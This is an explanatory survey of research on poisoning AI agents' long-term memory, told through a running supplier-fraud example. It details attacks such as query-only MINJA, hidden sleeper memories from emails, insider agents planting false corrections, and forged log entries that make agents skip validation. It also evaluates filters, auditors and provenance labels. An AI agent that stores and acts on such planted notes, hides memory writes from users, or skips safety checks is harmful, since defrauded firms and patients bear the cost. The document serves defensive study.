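Systems that rewrite what they save do not always store planted text. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in one tool result and traced it through five memory systems. Four of them stored some form of it in about 98% or more of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, stored it in 61%.

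But an attacker can plan for the rewriting. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed that models usually keep proper names intact when they paraphrase. They made the phrase that later retrieves the planted note resemble a name, and linked it to the false content in one sentence so that the extractor would not separate them. Their attack succeeded in up to 95% of trials.

### Asking the agent ordinary questions

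*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) began this line of research. It introduced MINJA, an attack that needs only the access any user has, whereas earlier attacks relied on the attacker being able to edit the store directly.

MINJA works on agents that save each question with their own reasoning in a set of records shared by all users, and reuse the most similar records as worked examples. Suppose the agent looks up medical files. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange. The attacker asks again with a shorter remark, and the saved examples help the agent make the same switch. Eventually the store holds a normal-looking question about A, saved with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent may copy the switch and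 return B's prescription.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of patients, drugs, products or quiz terms, they sent 10 or 15 attack questions mixed with harmless ones from other users, then asked new questions about the victim. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained the reasoning for the wrong target. The average success rate was 76.8%, but it varied a lot between tasks. It was 57% on one medical database and 90% on another, and for the shopping agent it was 77% with GPT-4 and 99% with GPT-4o.

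Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2% for the medical and shopping agents, so a firm that only monitors overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack. The shopping agent saved only exchanges that the user judged to have ended in a correct purchase, which is little protection when the user is the attacker. The pump firm would be exposed to MINJA if it let suppliers ask an agent about their invoices and that agent shared a store with the purchasing agent.

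### Leaving a document for the agent to read

An outsider who cannot talk to an agent can still plant a false memory through a document the agent reads. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied this attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The document causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation touches on the subject. For example, a marketing page could make the assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand.

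They used a language model to improve the wording of the attack over many rounds, until one template could carry any false memory in any document. They then tested it on 700 pairs of documents and false memories, 500 about the user's preferences or beliefs and 200 about actions an agent should take. The table gives results for assistants that write their own memories.

| Model | False preference stored | False instruction for actions stored | Acted on in a related agent task, once retrieved |
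|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The optimised wording made a large difference. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, got false preferences into GPT-5.4's memory only 3% of the time. The surrounding software also mattered, as GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

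The paper's claim that poisoned memories lead to the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of cases comes from the last column. It applies only to memories that the assistant had already retrieved. The ICML abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes the same range as a share of successful injections, which would be a stronger result than the experiment measured. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the stages, the rate for related tasks was 41% to 74% for preferences and 3% to 66% for agent actions, depending on the model.

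For unrelated tasks it was at most 5%. A false note about Tarn Valley's bank account would probably not affect an order for gaskets from another supplier, but a search would find it when the next Tarn Valley invoice came in.

A sleeper attack can still fail if the agent mentions the new memory in its reply. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added this to the criteria for judging an attack. Its benchmark, WhisperBench, delivers one hostile email among harmless ones through a working mail server. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, does not reveal this in its visible reply, and acts differently in a later session because of the memory.

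Their attack, MemGhost, is a language model trained to write such emails. Training used a local imitation of a personal agent and rewarded MemGhost when the agent saved a false memory without mentioning it. The trained model writes each email in one attempt, without feedback from the victim. On 56 cases not used in training, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

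In the sleeper study, Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false instructions for actions. The two experiments used different agents and different false memories, so the figures do not contradict each other. But one low result does not show that a model is generally hard to poison.

Users can't be relied on to notice a bad write, because they normally see the agent's replies but not its tool calls. Many personal agents also check the inbox on a schedule, unwatched, and send a message only if something seems urgent. If the pump firm's agent reads the invoice mailbox every half hour, anyone who knows the address has a way to write to the store, and the agent may not send a reply for a buyer to read.

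### Posting in a channel that others share

When an agent serves a whole group, the attacker can be one of the people the agent is supposed to obey. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this cross-user poisoning. One member of a shared channel tells the agent about a supposed rule, for instance that every reminder should include a certain link. The agent accepts this as a normal request and applies it when setting reminders for everyone else.

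The experiments used existing tests of airline, office and Slack tasks, adapted so that several simulated users worked with one agent. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's actions while serving someone else. Attacks succeeded in 84.9% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4, 69.4% with GPT-4.1, 51.0% with GPT-4.1-mini and 18.8% with GPT-4.1-nano. On the office and Slack tasks, standard prompt injections hidden in documents succeeded less than 4% of the time with each of these models.

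Patlan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how developers train the models. A model learns to distinguish the system, the user and the assistant, but not one user from another, so it treats a rule from one member as a rule from the group. When given five tasks after a successful attack, the agent usually went wrong on at least four.

In this experiment the attacker poisoned the channel's running transcript, and a separate memory store might behave differently. But an agent that condenses a channel into lasting notes would condense the attacker's rule along with everything else. The pump firm should count every guest in its shared channels as someone who can write to the store, and colleagues who turn hostile are a harder problem.

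Another paper called *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes directly. Across ten agents, poisoned memories shifted the response to the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories that arrived through another agent or a tool result did so more often than those from the user's own input, which is a reason to audit the tools and other agents before the message box.

### Whether a full store dilutes the attack

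Many of these experiments began with an almost empty store, which makes the attack look more effective than it would be against a fuller one. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a medical-records agent and varied the records already in the store. With an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question, it succeeded 6.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on Llama.

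Those results are for an agent that retrieves the three most similar records. When it retrieved ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The store held about ten records by then, six genuine and four from the attacker, so the agent was retrieving roughly all of them. The genuine records therefore seem to have weakened the attack even when the agent read the planted ones beside them, though much less than when they kept the planted ones from being retrieved.

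Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a hospital with millions of records, but their experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It tested 50 wordings of the attack on one pair of patients and one question. The agent also searched by counting how many characters differ between two texts, which disadvantaged the planted records because they mentioned a second patient number. *SMSR* (2026) analyses mathematically how other records dilute planted ones, as part of a defence with a guaranteed bound.

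Dong and colleagues had run a similar check on MINJA, with mixed results. As they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one medical database, but only from 96% to 89% on the other and from 99% to 98% on the shopping agent. Their harmless questions had nothing to do with the victim, whereas two of the six records in the later study did. A store's protection probably depends on how many genuine records compete for the same search, and its total size may matter little. The pump firm has years of notes on Tarn Valley, but an attacker could choose a supplier that the firm signed last week and has few notes about.

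The most thorough test so far is in *MemoryDojo*. Yang and colleagues filled each store with about 48 earlier sessions (some 500 messages) before the agent encountered the planted text. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, then did a series of tasks from four kinds of work.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs in which this happened at least once |
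|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

With the earlier sessions included, all five systems retrieved the planted text less often, and the attack later succeeded less often, than in the same test without them. Letta changed most, retrieving the planted text in 8% of later tasks instead of 56%. The systems stored the planted text about as often in both tests, so the older notes helped mainly by being retrieved in its place.

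A low failure rate per task can still affect many runs, as the last two columns show. Memora's agent went wrong in only about one later task in nineteen, but a run had about 21 later tasks on average, and at least one went wrong in 45% of runs. A planted note can cause harm each time an instance searches the store, and the pump firm's agents search it for every invoice.

A planted note can also be copied when an agent acts on it, because the record of what the agent did may go into the store as a new note with the same content. In the tests on a single kind of work, with optimised attack text, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included at least one of these copies. The copies look like the agent's own experience, and they remain in the store if an auditor deletes only the original note.

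### From the laboratory to real products

All the rates above come from researchers attacking agents they had set up themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran sleeper attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the counts show that the attack carries over to real products but are weak evidence of how often a fresh attempt would succeed.

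Patlan and colleagues added a commercial group agent, Continua, and an open-source one, ElizaOS, to their own Discord server, with no outside users involved. After a trick got around its safeguards, Continua put a link chosen by the attacker into another user's reminder. ElizaOS sent cryptocurrency to the wrong account.

The clearest evidence of real-world use comes from companies promoting themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described the practice in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* and named it AI Recommendation Poisoning. Businesses had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

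Microsoft counted attempts, and the number of assistants that saved the text is unknown. The text arrives as if the user had typed it, through a channel that the attacker in the study by Dash and colleagues could not use. A system that trusts the user's messages and distrusts documents would therefore trust this text. If a buyer at the pump firm clicked such a button on a supplier's site, the store could gain a note praising that supplier, with the buyer apparently as its source.

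These companies wanted recommendations, which is a less harmful aim than diverting payments. But their attempts show that planting memories does not require a skilled attacker, and that an ordinary supplier with a marketing budget may do it. None of the studies measured how common more harmful attempts are.

### Tracing the routes into a particular store

A firm can find many of the routes into its store by sending a harmless made-up fact down each one it can think of. The pump firm could invent a fact that appears nowhere else, such as a fictitious supplier's preferred colour of packing tape, and put a different version in an email, an attachment, a supplier's web page, a tool result and a message from another agent. After the agents have done their normal work, someone searches the store for each version to see which routes reached it. The firm should run the test on a copy of the system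 to keep the false facts out of the real store.

Searching for the exact words can miss text that the agent has rewritten. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort what it found into exact copies, rewordings that kept the meaning, and fragments, and the firm could do the same. The firm should search skills and summaries as well as the main memory files. It should repeat the test with a long conversation that forces compaction, and with a scheduled run that no human started, since each can save text that a short supervised session would not.

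For each version that reached the store, the firm can start a new instance on a related task and see whether the fact appears in its context. A fact about packing tape tests only storage and retrieval, because it gives the agent no reason to act. To test whether the agent acts on a note, the firm needs one with a visible but harmless effect, such as a request to copy a dummy address on orders to the fictitious supplier.

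## Guarding against contributors who are already trusted

Even if the pump firm stops all outsiders from writing to its store, its own agents still have to write there. One of them may be hostile, either because a dishonest contractor runs it or because a prompt injection took it over partway through its work. A list of permitted writers won't stop such an agent, because the agent is already on the list.

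### Planting a claim while giving the right answer

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested how much harm such an agent can do just by taking part in its team's work. They call their attack the Multi-Agent Insider Memory Poisoning Attack (MIMPA). In their setup, a team of three agents answers multiple-choice questions by debate. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the other two answers and may revise its own, and the majority decides. If the team is right, the system stores the whole debate. Before each new question, it shows the team the three most similar stored debates.

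One of the three agents works for the attacker. It knows a question that the team will face later and which wrong answer it wants the team to give, but it does not know the right answer. Ten other questions come first, and the hostile agent can plant a claim in up to three of them. It picks the ones most like the target question, answers them properly and adds a remark. The remark describes the target question, gives a false "correction" for it and says that the correction applies only to that case. Because the remark is irrelevant to the current question, the team usually still answers correctly, and the debate is stored as a success. When the target question arrives, the hostile agent points to the stored remark and urges the others to apply it.

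Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams, and MMLU-Pro requires reasoning in many subjects. All the agents ran on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The table shows how often the team switched to the attacker's answer on questions it had answered correctly without an attack.

| Benchmark | Memory | Claim planted, attacker present | Claim planted, attacker absent | Claim only stated directly |
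|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Basic | 79.5% | 60.2% | 18.1% |
| MedMCQA | Basic | 79.1% | 49.3% | 11.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Basic | 32.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Selective | 34.2% | 13.9% | 25.3% |
| MedMCQA | Selective | 39.5% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Selective | 22.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |

With the basic memory, planting the claim before the debate made the attack four to nine times as effective as stating it during the debate. Most of the effect remained when an honest agent replaced the attacker for the target question. A firm that removes a hostile agent therefore still has to deal with what the agent left in the store.

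The selective memory was G-Memory, an existing system that draws general lessons from past debates and shows the team only one full debate. When a planted debate for the target question was stored, G-Memory retrieved one 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 87% to 100% for the basic memory. This weakened the attack on all three benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a planted claim with no attacker present did worse than an attacker who simply argued for the wrong answer.

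The attacker in this study knows a lot in advance, including the exact question and the order of the tasks. An attacker in a purchasing department could have similar knowledge, because invoices arrive on a schedule and a contractor's agent may well know which supplier the firm will pay next. But the experiment used only multiple-choice questions and ran each condition once, so the percentages may not carry over to other work.

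### Why agents believed the store over a colleague

Agents can challenge a claim that one speaker makes in discussion, but they may defer to the same claim when it comes from a stored record. One MedMCQA question was about choosing a drug to make the womb contract in a patient with heart disease. When the attacker argued directly for the wrong answer, an honest agent objected that a different drug was the one to avoid, and the team kept the right answer. When the same claim came from a stored debate, an honest agent again acknowledged the danger of that other drug but followed the stored guidance.

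Ahn and Chang found the same pattern when they measured the agents' confidence, using Gemma4-31B because gpt-5.4-nano's probabilities are not available. With a planted claim in memory, honest agents gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 0.61 before the attacker had spoken. In the second round, the average was 0.86 if the attacker pointed to the record and 0.59 if the attacker was absent. When the attacker stated the claim without a record, the average was 0.03.

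They attribute this to agents reading a stored claim as the team's own successful experience. But the team's success is evidence only for its final answer, not for an unrelated remark in the same debate. The agents' instructions encouraged the confusion by describing each record as one kept after the team "reached a verified successful outcome".

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. A stored claim also reached the honest agents before they had formed an answer, and it could appear in as many as three records. Rerunning the attack with the same records but a neutral description would show how much the mention of success contributes.

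Agents running gpt-5.4-nano resisted the attack better when they could work out the answer themselves. When the system retrieved a planted debate, the team of agents gave the attacker's answer to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with more than 80% on the other two benchmarks. But one agent calculated the correct price of $4,210.78 and then chose the attacker's $4,738.42 because the stored correction matched the question.

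Gemma4-31B did not show this advantage. With the basic memory, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of its MMLU-Pro questions, nearly as often as on TruthfulQA (92.6%) and MedMCQA (89.9%). This may be because Gemma ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. But when the attacker only argued with it, the same model changed its answer on just 2.4% of MMLU-Pro questions. Testing whether agents resist a dishonest colleague's arguments can therefore create false confidence that they will also resist poisoned notes in their own memory.

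Agents were also more likely to follow a narrow claim than a broad one. On TruthfulQA, the false correction alone succeeded 56.6% of the time. Adding a description of the matching question raised this to 67.5%, and restricting the correction to that question raised it to 79.5%. A good warning about Tarn Valley is also limited to one supplier and one decision, which keeps it from spreading too far. Agents therefore can't treat narrow wording as a sign that a warning is honest.

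### False memories of past success and finished checks

An attacker can also forge the whole experience. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that starts with a document an agent reads while working, such as a software project's README file. The document contains code that, when the agent runs it, builds a store of supposedly successful past tasks. The agent then consults these records as examples of how to do its job.

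Srivastava and He tested this on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that ran on GPT-4o. Its store held 100 records that gave sound advice and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as marking data as validated without checking it. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent made 48 retrievals, and 23 of them (47.9%) returned one of the bad records. That rate is about five times the bad records' share of the store. The search combined the best matches by keyword with the best matches by meaning, so a bad record had to score well on only one of the two.

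The paper describes the agent as adopting the unsafe shortcuts, but its figures measure only retrieval. The attacker's code wrote the 100 harmless records too, so the test cannot show how often an agent would retrieve the bad ones from among notes a firm had built up itself.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, forged entries in a different kind of record, the agent's log of its own reasoning and decisions. An agent consults this log to avoid repeating work, so a forged entry can record that a safety check is already complete. This avoids an explicit instruction to skip the check, which a simple filter might catch.

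In the main test, an agent imports patient records into a clinical database and should validate them first. The attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin, but cannot change its instructions or watch it work. The attacker adds three forged entries recording that an earlier stage has validated this source, then ten more rounds of entries, each citing a growing number of previous runs as precedent. That number is the count of forged entries so far.

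The researchers ran 50 trials in each setting and counted a success only if the same agent behaved safely with a clean memory. The clinical agent skipped validation in every trial, whether it ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. A question-answering agent skipped its checks in 52% of trials, and a shopping agent did so in 48%. Those two could also use retrieved passages or product listings, while the clinical agent had to make a yes-or-no decision with no evidence besides its log. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. Their explanation fits the results on MMLU-Pro with gpt-5.4-nano, though the three tasks differ in other ways. All the tests were simulations with fairly old models.

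Digital signatures would not expose these entries because, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, the entries arrive through an authorised channel and the system would sign them like any others. The attacker also filled in the entries' metadata, naming the agent as the source and marking each entry as verified. This attacker cannot forge a record that only the software carrying out the agent's actions can write. At the pump firm, a hostile agent could write "the buyer rang Tarn Valley" in the store, but it could not add a call to the phone system's own log.

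### From one agent's notes to the whole team's

Many systems give each agent private notes and copy, or "promote", some of them to a store that the whole team reads. A hostile agent can write a note that looks like ordinary experience and, once the system promotes it, influence agents it has never exchanged messages with. Monitoring the messages between agents would miss this.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, studied this kind of spread in teams of eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker. Each run had 200 tasks, with three rounds of communication per task. The clearest results come from AppWorld, where agents had to choose the right action in simulated apps. In randomly connected teams running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, at least half of the honest agents were right on 99% of tasks without an attack and on 74% with one. Under attack, that share fell by 19.5 percentage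 points between the first round and the third. The decline is consistent with agents repeatedly retrieving and reusing the planted notes, though Xiong and colleagues caution that it does not prove this.

They also report how often an honest agent both retrieved a planted note and failed its task. In randomly connected teams running gemma-4-31B without any defence, this happened in 87.0% of the honest agents' final outputs on InjectAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tools. That figure probably overstates the harm, because randomly connected Gemma teams succeeded on only 45.8% of tasks there even when nobody attacked them, so some agents would have failed anyway. Three of the eight agents were also hostile, which is a lot for a firm that controls who joins the team.

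Promotion, the step that moves a private note into the shared store, seems to be the most important point to intervene. When the researchers removed one check at a time from their own defence, performance dropped most without the check on promotion. Once a note is shared, a reader may mistake one agent's view for something the team knows, unless the author's name stays attached.

### How condensing removes the author

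Authorship often disappears without an attacker. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system stores as fact that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and a later step gives her access she should not have. Kwon calls this factwashing.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often claims gain authority when conversation histories are condensed. They built 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim, while in the other the same claim comes only from a source with no authority to decide the matter, such as a document or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven models condensed these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one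 claim without authority became a plain fact, preference or rule. The remaining combination avoided this only by dropping every such claim.

On average, the models dropped 74.0% of the claims without authority, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and kept 17.8% without them. Of the claims that survived, the share that had gained authority was therefore

$$\frac{17.8}{17.8 + 8.2} \approx 68\%.$$

When the researchers told the models to keep the claim but said nothing about its source, 55.8% of all the claims gained authority. That figure fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve who said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, and the models still kept about as many claims.

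Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a single stored claim and a task that depended on it. The agents should have acted only if the user had authorised the claim.

| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
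| The claim with its source, and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Agents that received only the claim acted equally often in both cases, because they could not tell the cases apart. Naming the source in the text made surprisingly little difference. The effective fix was a separate label stating whether the user had authorised the claim, a trusted source had attested to it, or nobody had endorsed it.

The attacker in this study could not alter the labels, but the one in Karamchandani and colleagues' study could write its own. The software that receives a note must set the label, because a hostile contributor will claim the highest authority. A label based only on the writer's role would also fail against an insider, whose role is genuine, so authority has to depend on the subject of the note. For example, a freight contractor's agent may be a good source on deliveries but have no say over bank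 details.

The format of a note affects whether its source survives condensing. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, with the source and degree of certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. A model then condensed each claim along with seven others into a total of 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the claim's standing in 30.3% of cases with fields and 14.4% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed text longer did not help.

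These limits are much tighter than most stores need, and even labelled fields often failed. The advantage nearly vanished on Sonnet when a claim's sources disagreed, because one field then had to hold two accounts. The sources also disagree in the Tarn Valley case, where the email and the supplier give different accounts of the request, so each account should have its own entry.

Ordinary software can also lose authorship. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a report on a deployed memory system, describes a step that merged similar notes and rebuilt their metadata from a fixed list of fields, which silently deleted the count of observations supporting each note. An early version of that count also sometimes included the same observation twice. The developers added an automatic test that compares total support before and after each merge. As another safeguard, *Mitigating Provenance-Role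 Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes requiring every stored claim to point to a passage of original text, so that a summary cannot rest only on an earlier summary.

### The Tarn Valley notes after condensing

Suppose a freight contractor's agent helps the pump firm to plan an order from Tarn Valley. It recommends a sensible delivery slot and mentions in passing that the supplier's new bank account is now in use. The order arrives on time, and the software files the session as a success. The overnight process then merges it with the warning from March:

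> Tarn Valley delivers reliably. Earlier query about bank details resolved; new account in use.

An instance that opens the next invoice has no reason to doubt this. It cannot see that the statement about the account came from a freight agent, or that the summarising model inferred the word "resolved". The punctual delivery seems to vouch for the whole note. A version that keeps each claim with its author would be longer but much safer:

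| Claim | Author | Source | May be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April order arrived on time. | Warehouse system | Delivery record D-0310 | Choosing a supplier |
| Tarn Valley's new account is in use. | Freight contractor's agent, session 5702 | None given | Nothing until a buyer has checked it |
| Tarn Valley did not send the email asking for payment to a new account. | D. Marsh, buyer | Email M-2217, call record C-0093 | Refusing the change requested in the email |

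The software fills in the last three columns, and the summarising model may shorten only the first. The paying instance cannot tell from the table who is right, because Tarn Valley could have changed its bank after the March call. But it can see that nothing supports the claim about the new account, and that it should ask a buyer to ring the supplier again. If the firm later finds that the contractor's agent is hostile, it can also search for everything that agent contributed.

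The firm can use Zhan and colleagues' method to test whether its store preserves who made each claim. On a copy of the system, a buyer and the freight agent record the same harmless claim, each about a different fictitious supplier, and the overnight process runs several times. If the two notes then differ only in the supplier's name, the store no longer shows who made each claim.

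## Checking notes when they are written, retrieved and acted on

A defence can keep a planted note out of the store, keep instances from retrieving it, or keep them from acting on it. Genuine warnings go through the same stages, so the pump firm needs to know what share of planted notes each defence stops and what share of genuine warnings it blocks.

### Dividing the store

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends giving each part of a store its own named path, such as one per user and one for shared product knowledge. Each agent can access only certain paths. If an injected instruction makes an agent request another path, the access system refuses the request. AWS also advises setting alarms for agents that write unusually often or try to read outside their paths.

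The firm could keep a separate section of notes for each supplier, which the agents dealing with that supplier can read. A planted note about Tarn Valley would then not affect orders from other suppliers, though it would reach the same agents as a genuine warning about Tarn Valley. But if one fraudster impersonated three suppliers, no agent would see all three attempts unless some process read across the sections.

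How much agents lose by not sharing depends on the work. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave teams of four specialist agents both useful and harmful tasks. In some teams each agent kept a private memory, and in others every agent could see the full history of actions, observations and reasoning. Some teams had a coordinator who passed on all messages, while in others the agents talked directly. These are the results for GPT-4o, with private memory first and shared memory second:

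| Work | Team | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Direct | 81.0% → 97.6% | 7.0% → 8.0% |
| Web browsing | Coordinator | 97.6% → 95.2% | 31.0% → 33.0% |
| Coding | Direct | 54.0% → 62.0% | 20.6% → 15.0% |
| Coding | Coordinator | 48.0% → 38.0% | 17.5% → 23.8% |
| Desktop use | Direct | 0% → 0% | 13.6% → 18.2% |
| Desktop use | Coordinator | 0% → 0% | 9.1% → 9.1% |

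Sharing memory greatly helped the browsing team that had no coordinator, with almost no loss of security. In coding, it made one kind of team safer and more useful but made the other kind worse on both counts. Hagag and colleagues suggest that seeing the shared code may help agents recognise a harmful request, but that shared context can also help them carry one out. The effect also varied by model, with harmful completions rising from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B and falling from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4 when memory was shared.

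Some of these differences are tiny. In desktop use, for example, the number of harmful tasks rose from six to eight out of 44. The harmful requests also came from the user, and nobody poisoned the memory, so the results are little evidence of how far a planted note would spread. They show that a firm can't assume sharing is safer than isolation, or the reverse, and has to test its own arrangement.

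### Filtering text before an agent saves it

A filter examines incoming text and removes or blocks whatever looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues ran the attacks in MPBench, their memory-poisoning benchmark, against four filters designed to stop ordinary prompt injection. They separated attacks with visible signs, such as a command to remember something, from attacks that look like ordinary facts or records.

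| Filter | All attacks caught | With visible signs | Without visible signs | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, was clearly the best filter, but it missed more than half of the attacks without visible signs. Adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped little. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.7%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.3%. PromptArmor detected slightly fewer attacks and raised slightly more false alarms.

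Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a burden when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 incoming texts are hostile, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and flag about 999 harmless ones. Genuine warnings may be wrongly flagged more often than most text, because a note about a forged email tends to contain commands such as "do not pay" and may quote the forgery.

Attackers can also train against such defences. Zhang and colleagues tested emails written by their attack model, MemGhost, against three defences. DataSentinel, which inspects each email, missed 91.6% of them. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text, saved the false memory in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG reviews the full record of what the agent did, including its tool calls. It missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on an agent built with the Claude Code SDK.

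Having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done was better at exposing the attack. Full success against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, but it usually disclosed this in its reply. The request helps only if someone reads the reply and removes the note, which is unlikely during scheduled inbox checks.

A filter also has to check the documents that agents retrieve. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) hid an instruction in a document that agents retrieved while working. Two of the defences examined only the user's message, so they missed the instruction. Three small detectors read the document but did not flag it, because it resembled a normal compliance memo. Three frontier models flagged it, so a firm may need to pay for a strong model to check retrieved documents.

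*SMSR* argues on theoretical grounds against relying on content alone, because for any question an attacker can write fluent text that is relevant enough to pass a filter and still contains a false claim. The paper presents this as a proof about every filter that judges only content, which is too strong, since a filter that rejects everything is safe, though useless. But the argument is convincing for filters that admit normal business text, because a note such as "Tarn Valley confirmed its new account by phone" reads the same whether or not the call took place.

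### Auditing the work that produced a note

An auditor can check how a note came about as well as what it says. Ahn and Chang had a language model review three team debates in which their hostile agent could plant a false claim, and the later debate in which the team answered the target question. The model gave each debate a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and they treated a score above 50 as an alarm. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the answer and set off no alarm.

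| Benchmark | Success without auditor | Success with auditor | Attacks flagged in the planting debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 32.5% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5% | 45.8% | 33.7% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% | 67.2% | 3.0% |

These figures are for the basic memory. The auditor did worst on medical questions, where the false claims were hard to recognise without specialist knowledge. Its alarms on the final debate would also have come after the team had given its answer. The auditor reviewed only episodes with an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often it would raise false alarms about honest teams. The pump firm's auditor would have much the same difficulty as the auditor had with medical questions, because nothing in a conversation shows which bank account a supplier really uses.

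### Labels that pass to a note's descendants

A label can record that a note came from outside the firm, but an agent may then summarise the note and save the summary as its own work. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) makes the summary inherit the label. The software records which notes and documents were in the agent's context when it wrote a new note, and treats them as the new note's parents.

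Each note $c$ has a level of distrust $u(c)$, from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material. Each parent $p$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced the new note. With a threshold $\theta$, the rule is

$$u(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c)>\theta} u(p).$$

A new note is trusted only as much as the least trusted note that clearly influenced it. The low-trust label carries through a chain of summaries of any length if each note's influence on the next is above the threshold.

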